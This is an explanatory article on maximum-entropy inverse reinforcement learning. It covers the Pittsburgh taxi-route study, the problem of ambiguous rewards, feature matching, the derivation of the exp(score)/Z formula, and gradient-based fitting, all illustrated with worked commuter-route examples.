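# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: inferring preferences from behaviour

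## What it takes to infer a reward from behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is a statistical method for inferring the preferences of a person, an animal or a machine from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number attached to each step of behaviour, and searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, the wider family that MaxEnt IRL belongs to, starts from recorded behaviour and infers the reward.

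Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and built it to model taxi drivers. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in and around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The traces record each driver's route but not the reasons for it, so the method has to infer whether the driver was saving time, avoiding left turns or keeping off small roads.

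### The driver as a Markov decision process

A state is the driver's situation, which in the Pittsburgh model means the road segment the car is on. An action is a choice open to the driver there, such as turning left at the next junction. The model had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a route from home to work. A demonstration is a trajectory that the analyst has observed and wants to learn from. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70% chance of turning left at a particular junction.

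The reward is the number the model attaches to a step, standing for how much the driver wants it. Most of what happens on a commute is unwelcome, so most of the numbers are negative, and a negative reward is a cost. To keep the problem manageable, the analyst usually builds the reward out of features, which are measurable quantities such as minutes, tolls or left turns. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 of them, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. With f(s) for the list of features of a state s and θ for a list of weights, one per feature, the reward is

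R(s) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₖfₖ(s).

The rewards along a route add up to the trajectory's score. This score equals the sum of the route's total minutes, total tolls and so on, each multiplied by its weight.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. They are trivial on a road map, where a left turn leads to the street on the left, but not for a helicopter in gusty wind.

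The analyst supplies the states, the possible actions, how actions change states, the features and the demonstrations, and the method returns the feature weights, θ. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's tastes do not depend on the destination, which let them fit a single set of weights to thousands of trips. The result depends heavily on the choice of features. If drivers avoid a street because it is badly lit and no feature records lighting, the avoidance will be reflected in the weights on other features that dark streets have in common.

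### Copying the driver instead

An analyst could copy the behaviour instead of inferring a reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into these two approaches. Behavioural cloning learns a mapping from states to the actions the expert took in them, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the objective behind the actions. Cloning can work well. ALVINN, a small neural network that Carnegie Mellon researchers built in the 1980s, drove a vehicle across North America by mapping camera images to steering commands.

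Long, goal-directed routes are harder to clone. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, trained a classifier to choose a robot's next move on a map made from overhead laser readings. It typically predicted the teacher's move 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes still matched the teacher's poorly. If errors are independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy gets ten moves in a row right only about one time in five, and a wrong move can leave the robot somewhere the teacher never went.

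A reward also carries over to new situations more easily than a policy does. If a city closes a bridge, a table of what a driver does at each junction becomes out of date for every junction on the way to the bridge. The driver's dislike of delay presumably hasn't changed, so a planner can use it to compute new routes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and add that even a small change in the noise of the environment can make a learned policy unusable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an application of this idea in Google Maps, where a route-preference model with 360 million parameters was fitted to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

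This advantage depends on having found the right reward, and several rewards may fit the same record. Suppose a driver always takes a motorway that needs 20 minutes and charges a $3 toll, although a free back road would take 30. These choices show only that a dollar bothers the driver less than 3⅓ minutes of delay. If the toll doubles to $6, a driver who minds a dollar as much as one minute will stay on the motorway, while one who minds it as much as three minutes will switch to the back road, even though their earlier records were identical. Lazzati and Metelli make the general point that rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting.

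### The zero-reward problem

Control engineers met this ambiguity decades before machine learning researchers did. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) published *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, and a year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the general problem of finding the set of all performance indices for which a given control law (a policy, in the terms used here) is optimal. He solved it completely for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning with *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Economists were meanwhile fitting closely related models of choice.

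Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to Markov decision processes and characterised every reward under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward every route scores zero, so all policies are optimal, including the driver's. Requiring only that a reward make the observed behaviour optimal therefore does not rule out the zero reward, whatever the driver did.

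Observing the same driver in the same city more carefully does not help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why no single experiment can rule out the zero reward, even one that reveals the agent's whole policy. An agent that wants nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with firm preferences. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore wrongly classify the agent with preferences as indifferent.

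Excluding the all-zero reward achieves little, because a reward a millionth the size of the true one ranks all the routes in the same order. Ng and Russell suggested a heuristic: among the rewards that fit, choose one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which they could do efficiently with linear programming. This is a sensible way to break ties, but the driver's preferences may not be that pronounced. Researchers still call the basic problem ill-posed, with the all-zero reward as the standard example, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

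### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on recovering the true reward and asked for something weaker, a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that is. Their tool is the feature expectation, the average total of each feature over the trajectories a policy produces:

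μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … ], with actions chosen by policy π.

The discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later steps count for less. We can leave it out for short trips that end at a destination, as in this invented example of a commuter with four routes and ten recorded mornings.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Commuter's mornings | Another mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | $3 | 6 | 4 |
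| Back road | 30 | none | 3 | 3 |
| Old bridge | 35 | $3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring road | 25 | $3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average per morning | | | 24.5 min, $2.10 | 24.5 min, $2.10 |

If the reward is linear in the features, the expected score of a policy is θ · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected score for every possible θ. Suppose the commuter's score falls by 1 for each minute and by 2 for each dollar. Both mixes in the table then score −28.7 a morning, and they would also tie under any other pair of weights. When the feature expectations differ, the gap in expected score between a policy and the expert is θ · (μ(π) − μ(expert)). If the weights have length at most one and the two feature expectations lie within ε of each other, the policy's expected score is therefore within ε of the expert's, and the analyst doesn't need to learn θ to guarantee this. If the true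 reward is only roughly linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

Abbeel and Ng find such a policy by repetition. Starting from an arbitrary policy, the algorithm computes the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then solves the Markov decision process for the best policy under those weights, adds that policy to the collection and starts again. When the margin falls below ε, the analyst can inspect the collection and pick a policy, or else mix several of them by lottery so that the averages come out close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations that suffices, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

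m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear, which is good news for anyone with a city-sized map. The bound is very cautious all the same. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it comes to about 1.9 million trajectories, whereas in the authors' own grid-world test a few were enough to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than the copying methods needed.

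In Abbeel and Ng's other experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from courteous to deliberately hitting other cars, and the algorithm reproduced every style recognisably. The weights mostly made sense. Collisions got a negative weight in the courteous style and a positive one when the driver sought them out. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout, so the recording held no direct evidence of a preference between the lanes on either side. Yet the algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only the algorithm's performance, not its weights, and this example is a good reason not to read such weights as preferences.

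The other mix in the table matches the commuter's averages perfectly, but it sends the car along the ring road three mornings in ten, and the commuter never goes that way. Feature matching alone gives no reason to prefer one mix to the other. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a car that drives acceptably, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to predict the commuter's route or understand the commuter's tastes. Feature matching also copies the commuter's mistakes. At the prices above, taking the motorway every morning would cost 26, less than the 28.7 that a faithful match reproduces.

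### Planning with a margin

Ratliff and colleagues went back to the idea of making the demonstrated behaviour stand out, and refined it. Maximum-margin planning looks for small weights θ such that, for every demonstration τᵢ and every alternative τ,

θ · f(τᵢ) + slackᵢ ≥ θ · f(τ) + L(τ, τᵢ).

The loss L measures how far the alternative strays from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The demonstration must outscore each alternative by a margin that grows with L, so the margin is much larger for a route through the wrong half of the city than for one that differs by a block. The slack is the amount by which a demonstration falls short of this margin, and the method minimises the squared length of θ plus a penalty on the slack. Setting all the weights to zero now incurs a penalty, because every alternative then scores the same as the demonstration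 instead of worse.

From a single path drawn on a satellite image, the method learned to keep to the roads in a region outside its training data. Trained on a different path, it learned to stay hidden among the trees. Ratliff and colleagues aimed only to reproduce the output. They were agnostic about whether a real reward lay behind it and did not claim to have found anybody's true reward.

Difficulties begin when the demonstrations are imperfect, as records of people's behaviour usually are. The commuter in the table once took the old bridge, which was 15 minutes slower than the motorway for the same toll. No weights that penalise time can make the bridge the best route. The motorway, the back road and the bridge can all be optimal only if their scores are equal, which forces the weight on minutes, and then the weight on tolls, to zero, leaving only the degenerate reward.

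Slack lets the method return weights even when the demonstrations conflict, but those weights don't capture how often each choice is made. Take someone who alternates evenly between two routes, with no others available. On half the mornings, the motorway must outscore the back road by the margin, and on the other half the reverse must hold. Moving the weights away from zero can reduce the slack on one set of mornings only by increasing it at least as much on the other, so no weights give less total slack than zero weights. Since the method prefers small weights, it returns zero. If the driver takes one route more often, the weights favour it and the planner predicts that route every day, with no estimate of how often the driver will take the other.

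According to Ziebart and colleagues, the main weakness of the margin approach is that it struggles when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They add that this can happen even when the driver has made no mistake, because the model may have left out part of the situation. For example, a detour to drop a child at school looks like an error if no feature records the school. Their method keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature expectations match, but doesn't require each demonstration to be optimal. It gives every route a probability that rises exponentially with its score.

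## Assigning a probability to each trajectory

The exponential form follows from requiring the trajectory probabilities to reproduce the average features of the demonstrations and otherwise be spread as evenly as possible. The derivation below assumes that each action has a predictable outcome, as when following a route on a road map. The formula changes when outcomes are random.

The measure of spread is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. For a distribution P over trajectories τ it is

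H(P) = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ),

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain. With N trajectories it reaches its highest value, ln N, when all of them are equally likely.

The commuter with four routes averaged 24.5 minutes and $2.10 a morning. Any mix with those averages must put 30% on the back road, the only free route, but the other three can share the remaining 70% in many ways. The first two rows of this table show the extremes, and every other matching mix lies between them.

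| Mix | Motorway | Back road | Ring road | Old bridge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter's mornings | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Another mix | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 1.09 |
| Highest entropy | 46.9% | 30% | 19.7% | 3.4% | 1.15 |

### Jaynes's argument

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, which he described as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Holmes explains in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes thought equal probabilities the least prejudiced choice for someone who knows nothing about the alternatives. Someone who knows a little more should use all of that information and nothing else. An analyst who knows only the commuter's two averages has no grounds for ruling out the ring road, as the first row does, or the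 old bridge, as the second row does.

*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) added a counting argument. Ten mornings split 6, 3 and 1 between three routes can occur in 840 different orders, while a split of 4, 3 and 3 can occur in 4,200. The gap widens quickly as the number of mornings grows. Over a hundred mornings with the commuter's averages, the split with the most possible orders is 46 on the motorway, 30 on the back road, 21 on the ring road and 3 on the bridge. It can occur in about 18 billion times as many orders as a split of 60, 30, 0 and 10. Jaynes proved that, in the long run, the split with the most possible orders is the one with the highest entropy.

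The counting predicts well only if nothing else favours some orders over others, and a commuter may have habits that the averages don't reveal. Jaynes accepted this, and held that the prediction is reliable when the analysis includes every constraint at work and that a persistent mismatch means one is missing. His example was the physics of around 1900, when Gibbs's maximum-entropy calculations gave the wrong heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, and the wrong values were one of the first clues to quantum theory.

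In the commuter example, the highest-entropy mix uses the ring road about one morning in five, but the commuter didn't use it on any of the ten mornings observed. That would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so ten mornings are too few to conclude much. A hundred mornings without the ring road would be strong evidence that the analyst had left out a feature, perhaps roadworks.

Jaynes's argument is about what an analyst should believe given limited information. It gives no reason to think that commuters choose at random in these proportions. Establishing that would require evidence about how people choose.

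### Deriving the formula

Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory and F for the averages in the demonstrations. The task is to maximise H(P) subject to

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = F and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches an adjustable number to each constraint and adds the constraints to the quantity to be maximised. With a list of multipliers θ for the features and a single multiplier λ for the total, this gives

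L = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − F) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, a tiny change in the probability of any one trajectory leaves L unchanged. The derivative of L with respect to each P(τ) is therefore zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0.

Solving for the probability gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × exp(λ − 1).

The second factor is the same for every trajectory, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. It must therefore equal 1/Z, where Z is the sum of the first factor over all trajectories:

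P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)).

Since θ · f(τ) is the trajectory's score, this is the formula P(trajectory) = exp(score)/Z. Exponentials are always positive, so no probability is negative. The solution is also the only maximum, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear. The derivation works only if the analyst can match the averages without giving any trajectory zero probability. If every demonstration took the fastest route, for example, no finite weights would match the average time exactly.

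The reward weights entered the derivation as multipliers, without any assumption that the driver has a reward or tries to maximise anything. The same algebra would produce weights from a record of driftwood's movements, summarised by a few averages, so interpreting the weights as preferences is a separate step.

A feature can get a weight of zero even if the driver considered it. Jaynes showed that a constraint gets a multiplier of zero when the other constraints already imply it. For example, if matching minutes and tolls happens to produce the right average number of left turns, left turns get a weight of zero.

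Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general version. They look for the distribution that matches the features while minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution q, Σ P(τ) (ln P(τ) − ln q(τ)). The solution is proportional to q(τ) exp(score). If q is the same for every trajectory, minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the entropy. An analyst who uses the simpler version therefore implicitly treats all trajectories on the list as equally likely before any data arrive, so splitting one route into two trivial variants doubles its weight relative to the other routes.

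### A worked example with three routes

Suppose a driver has three ways to work, with weights of −0.268 per minute and −1.296 per toll.

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 10 | 1 | −3.976 | 0.0188 | 0.4 |
| Main road | 14 | 0 | −3.752 | 0.0235 | 0.5 |
| Scenic road | 20 | 0 | −5.360 | 0.0047 | 0.1 |

The numbers in the fifth column add up to Z, about 0.0469, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities. The averages are 13 minutes and 0.4 tolls. With only three routes, no other distribution would match these averages. Maximising entropy makes a difference when there are too many routes for the constraints to determine the distribution, as with the commuter's four routes and, far more so, with those of a whole city.

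By the ratio of the two weights, a toll counts as much as 4.8 extra minutes. The toll road saves only four minutes over the main road, so it scores slightly worse and is slightly less likely. The scenic road takes six minutes longer than the main road for the same toll, and exp(−0.268 × 6) is about 0.2, so it is a fifth as likely. Each extra minute reduces a route's odds by about 24%.

Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and Z are all multiplied by exp(5), about 148, and the factor cancels. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a score of zero has no special meaning in the formula.

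Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the trajectories' relative probabilities, because trajectories differ in their number of steps. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model included such a constant, a learned penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which made routes made up of many short segments less likely.

Doubling every score does change the probabilities, to about 38%, 60% and 2%. The order of the routes and the exchange rate of 4.8 minutes per toll stay the same, but the driver now chooses the best route more reliably. The formula is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, which describes how often a system in contact with a heat bath occupies each of its states. In physics terms, Z is the partition function and a trajectory's energy is its negative score, or equivalently its total cost, so trajectories with lower energy are more likely. *A Connection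 Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) treats MaxEnt IRL as a special case of energy-based models, which assign each possible observation an energy and make its probability fall exponentially as the energy rises.

The inverse temperature β is a factor that multiplies the score:

P(τ) = exp(β × score(τ)) / Z(β).

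| β | Toll road | Main road | Scenic road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 43% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0 the driver ignores the scores. As β grows, the driver's behaviour approaches that of the perfect optimiser in the earlier methods. The toll road's share rises at first, because it gains more from the scenic road than it loses to the main road, and then falls.

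Since β and the weights appear only as a product, doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights. Someone who cares mildly about time but chooses carefully looks the same in their behaviour as someone who cares strongly but chooses carelessly. Analysts usually set β to 1, so the size of the weights reflects both how much someone cares and how carefully they choose.

The formula also makes it possible to rule out the all-zero reward, which fitted every record of behaviour under the older requirement of optimality. That reward now predicts that the driver will take each route a third of the time, which a long enough record of 40, 50 and 10 per cent would contradict. The formula also allows for occasional bad choices. The scenic road is never the best route under these weights, but it has a probability of 10 per cent, so an analyst who sees the driver take it now and then need not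 conclude that the driver is indifferent to time.

### What the partition function does

Z depends on every route the driver could have taken, including routes nobody has recorded. Opening a good new road increases Z, which lowers the probability of every existing route even though their scores stay the same. These probabilities all fall by the same proportion, so the odds between any two existing routes do not change.

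Sums of this kind are useful for prediction as well. If an analyst has watched a driver go from A to B and wants to guess the destination, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the prior probability of each destination by a ratio:

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination).

Here Z(B → destination) is the partition function for routes from B to that destination. A driver who has been heading west has moved away from the eastern destinations, so the remaining routes to them are worse than those available at the start, and the ratio is small.

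A map with loops has infinitely many possible routes, so the sum may be infinite too. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this can happen even when every step has a negative reward. If the number of routes doubles with each additional step, for example, each step's reward must be below −ln 2, about −0.69. Otherwise the number of routes grows at least as fast as their exponentiated rewards shrink. In the taxi model, the researchers compared each trip with a limited set of reasonably good routes, which made the calculation faster and reduced the role of loops.

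### Probabilities of routes and probabilities of rewards

MaxEnt IRL uses a single list of reward weights to define a probability distribution over trajectories. If the toll road has a probability of 0.4, a driver with exactly these weights takes it on 40% of mornings. The 0.4 doesn't measure the analyst's confidence about the driver's tastes.

The method's probability distribution is over trajectories, but descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method as a search for "a distribution over reward functions", although its equations maximise the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and then select one weight vector.

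Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a distribution over rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before any observation, and use Bayes' theorem to update it on the expert's actions. Suppose an analyst considers two types of driver equally likely, one who takes the toll road 40% of the time and one who hates tolls and takes it 10% of the time. After the analyst sees the driver take the toll road once, the probability of the first type is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The 80% is the analyst's confidence in a reward, while the 40% and the 10% are probabilities of a route.

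Ramachandran and Amir argue for keeping the whole distribution over rewards because the evidence seldom identifies a single reward. In their example, an agent keeps choosing an action that may lead to any of three states, and a high reward in any one of the three would explain the choice. A method that returns a single answer has to pick one explanation or blend them, whereas a Bayesian analyst can report all three with their probabilities. However, the analyst has to justify a prior, and the distribution is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir had to approximate it by randomly sampling rewards.

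The two approaches are easy to confuse because they have much in common. Ramachandran and Amir also model behaviour with an exponential formula, in which the inverse temperature α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They appeal to maximum entropy too, but to justify a prior in which the rewards of different states are independent. An analyst can combine the methods by putting a prior on the weights and using exp(score)/Z as the probability of each trajectory.

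### Whole routes or single turns

Ramachandran and Amir's formula differs from MaxEnt IRL in another respect. It assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state, and the probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its turns:

P(action a | state s) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

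Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 separates from the other two at the first junction, while paths 1 and 2 share a road until a later fork. A model that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories gives each path a third, because their scores are equal. In the action model, the driver at the first junction compares the best route beyond each turn, finds them equally good and takes each turn half the time. Path 3 therefore gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each because the other half is split again at the fork. The action model's probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

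Under the action model, the best path may not be the most likely. If path 3 scores 0.2 less than the other two and α is 1, it still has a 45% probability, against 27.5% for each of the better paths. The trajectory model gives it 29% and the others 35.5% each.

Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira named this effect label bias in *Conditional Random Fields*, which studies programs that label sequences such as the words of a sentence. They describe a model that has to tell "rib" from "rob" one letter at a time. After the r, it divides its probability about equally between two branches, one for each word. The middle letter should determine which word is more likely, but each branch has only one possible next step and must pass on all the probability it received, so the two words stay about equally likely whatever the letter is. Lafferty and colleagues solved the problem by normalising once over the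 whole sequence, as Ziebart and colleagues later did with routes.

The driver's action model is less short-sighted than this, because a traffic jam beyond the second junction affects Q* at the first, and so affects the choice there. But Q* depends only on the best route beyond a turn, not on how many good routes there are. An analyst can correct for this and still use turn-by-turn probabilities by weighting each turn by the summed exponentials of all the routes that begin with it. The shared stretch then gets two thirds of the probability and the fork divides it evenly, so each path again gets a third.

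Ziebart and colleagues accept that turn-by-turn probabilities can represent the same distributions as their own model, but they object to learning those probabilities directly from counts of what drivers do. A road closure or a new destination can change the right probabilities all over the city, so each combination of closures and destination needs its own table, and most tables would have very little data.

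The 50, 25 and 25 split can also be plausible. Suppose paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass. A driver who sees the trip as a choice between two directions may well take each direction on half the mornings. The trajectory model assigns two thirds of the trips to the direction of the square, and three quarters if the analyst adds a third way round it. Equal thirds are more plausible when the driver regards all three paths as separate options. The action model also handles random outcomes more easily, since Q* is already an average over them.

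The trajectory model predicted taxi routes better than the action model. Ziebart and colleagues tested both on 7,403 trips kept out of the training set, giving each model the start and the destination. The trajectory model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action model, 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The average log probability of the actual routes was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the action model. If these are natural logarithms, the trajectory model gave a typical trip almost three times the probability that the action model did.

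The gain in predicting the single best route is therefore small, and the gain in the probabilities is larger. Some of the larger gain may arise because the researchers limited the trajectory model to a set of good routes, and a model that spreads its probability over fewer routes can give more to each.

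## Fitting the reward to demonstrations

The entropy argument gives the form exp(score)/Z but not the weights. An analyst finds the weights by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the ones that make the recorded trips most probable. For the driver with three routes, ten recorded trips (four on the toll road, five on the main road and one on the scenic road) give weights of −0.268 per minute and −1.296 per toll. With the exponential formula, maximum likelihood has the same solution as maximising entropy.

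### Why likelihood and entropy agree

The log probability of a trajectory is its score minus ln Z. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the average log-likelihood,

L(θ) = θ · F − ln Z(θ),

where F again stands for the average features of the demonstrations. Nothing else from the record enters the formula. Two commuters who both average 24.5 minutes and $2.10 a morning therefore get the same weights, even if one uses the ring road every week and the other never does.

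Now take any distribution P over trajectories that matches F, and write P_θ for the exponential distribution with weights θ. The average of ln P_θ under P is again θ · F − ln Z(θ), because P has the same average features as the demonstrations. By Gibbs's inequality, this average is never greater than the average of ln P under P, which is −H(P). It follows that

H(P) ≤ −L(θ)

for every matching P and every θ. The two sides are equal only if P and P_θ are the same distribution. The matching distribution with the highest entropy is therefore also the exponential distribution with the highest likelihood. For the commuter with four routes, the highest possible entropy was 1.15. Under the fitted weights the average log-likelihood of the ten mornings is −1.15, up from −1.39 when all four routes are equally likely.

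In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove the equivalence for a later version of the method by showing that both problems lead to the same weight updates. Researchers still use the matching constraint to recover rewards. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

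Maximum likelihood is a sensible way to estimate a driver's tastes only if drivers choose roughly as the exponential formula describes, an assumption that Jaynes's argument doesn't need.

### Observed minus predicted

To climb towards the highest likelihood, the analyst needs the slope of L with respect to each weight. The derivative of θ · F is F. The derivative of ln Z is

(1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

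which is the model's own feature expectation. The gradient, the list of all the slopes, is therefore

∇L(θ) = F − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or observed averages minus predicted averages. If drivers make more left turns than the model predicts, the analyst raises the weight on left turns. When every gap is zero, the features match and the climb is over.

When the reward is linear in the features, the second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature under the model (with several features, minus their covariance matrix). A variance is never negative, so L never curves upwards in any direction and has no separate lower peaks where the climb could end. L can have a flat top, for example if the analyst includes both minutes and seconds as features, since many pairs of weights then give the same probabilities. The action model, which gives each turn a probability based on the best route beyond it,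 lacks this guarantee. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a search for its most likely weights can get stuck in a local maximum.

In the three-route example, the ten trips average 13 minutes and 0.4 tolls. The table shows gradient ascent starting with both weights at zero and adding 0.05 times the gradient at each step.

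| Step | Weight per minute | Weight per toll | Predicted minutes | Predicted tolls | Gradient, minutes | Gradient, tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.67 | 0.33 | −1.67 | +0.07 |
| 1 | −0.083 | +0.003 | 13.35 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| 2 | −0.101 | 0.000 | 13.11 | 0.49 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| End | −0.268 | −1.296 | 13.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A weight's sign early in a fit is a poor guide to its final sign. The toll weight, for example, first moves the wrong way. At zero weights the model predicts the toll road for a third of the trips, but the driver took it on 40% of them, so the first update makes tolls slightly attractive. It also makes minutes unattractive. Since the toll road is also the fastest, its predicted share jumps to 47%, above the driver's 40%, and from then on the gradient pushes the toll weight down.

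The rest of the ascent is slow. At this step size, the toll weight needs about 1,200 steps to come within 0.01 of its final value, because the toll road combines a toll with a short journey and an error in one weight can largely compensate for an error in the other. Optimisers that take the curvature into account usually converge faster. Snoswell and colleagues used a standard one, L-BFGS-B.

The final weights give the familiar exchange rate of 4.8 minutes per toll, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate would fall to 3.0 minutes if one of the five main-road trips had used the toll road instead, and rise to 6.3 minutes if one of the four toll-road trips had used the main road.

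### The backward and forward passes

With three routes, the analyst can list them all and add up their exponentials. A city has too many routes for that, but the routes share most of their roads, so the analyst can work junction by junction.

Suppose the main road and the scenic road share their first eight minutes and then fork, with six more minutes by the main road or twelve by the scenic road. The toll road leaves directly from home. Write r(s, a) for the reward of the stretch of road that action a leads onto from place s, and s′ for the place where that stretch ends. The backward pass starts from the destination, where Z = 1, and computes for every earlier place

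Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

with the sum over the actions available at s. At the fork this gives exp(−0.268 × 6) + exp(−0.268 × 12), or 0.200 + 0.040 = 0.240. At home, the shared stretch contributes exp(−0.268 × 8) × 0.240 = 0.0282 and the toll road 0.0188. Together they make up the Z of about 0.0469 found earlier by listing the routes.

The probability of each action is its share of the sum:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).

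From home, the driver takes the toll road with probability 40% and heads for the fork with probability 60%. At the fork, the driver takes the main road with probability 0.200/0.240, or five sixths. Because Z(s′) includes every route beyond the turn, these probabilities agree with the formula for whole trajectories.

The forward pass starts at home, with an expected number of visits of one, and passes the visits along according to these probabilities:

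D(s′) = Σ D(s) P(a | s),

where the sum covers every way of arriving at s′. The fork gets 0.6 visits per trip, of which 0.5 continue on the main road and 0.1 on the scenic road. Multiplying the visits to each stretch by its features gives the predicted averages: 10 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.1 = 13 minutes, and 0.4 tolls.

The analyst then subtracts the predicted averages from the observed ones, adjusts the weights and repeats both passes. When trips run between different places, each needs its own start and destination, but all share the same weights. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the companion study of the taxi data, updated the weights after one randomly chosen trip at a time. Its update multiplies each cost by an exponential factor instead of adding to it, so a cost can shrink towards zero but never change sign.

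The fitting loop ends when the gaps between observed and predicted averages fall below some tolerance. In the three-route example, stopping when the toll averages are within 0.01 of each other would give a toll weight of about −1.17 and an exchange rate of 4.65 minutes per toll instead of 4.83, a negligible difference with only ten trips. A map with loops also needs a limit on route length, since Z may otherwise be infinite.

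### When a weight runs to infinity

Suppose another driver with the same three routes takes the main road eight times, the scenic road twice and the toll road never. The observed toll average is zero, but the model gives every route a positive probability, so the gradient for tolls is always negative. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the toll weight falls, and no finite weight maximises it.

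This can look like a successful fit because the gap shrinks at every step and the likelihood levels off, but the toll weight keeps falling. A stopping tolerance of 0.01 tolls per trip ends the search at a toll weight of about −5.2, and a tolerance of 0.001 ends it at about −7.6. Both weights reflect the analyst's tolerance more than the driver's tastes. The driver may hate tolls, but someone who takes the toll road on one trip in ten would also have a 35% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row.

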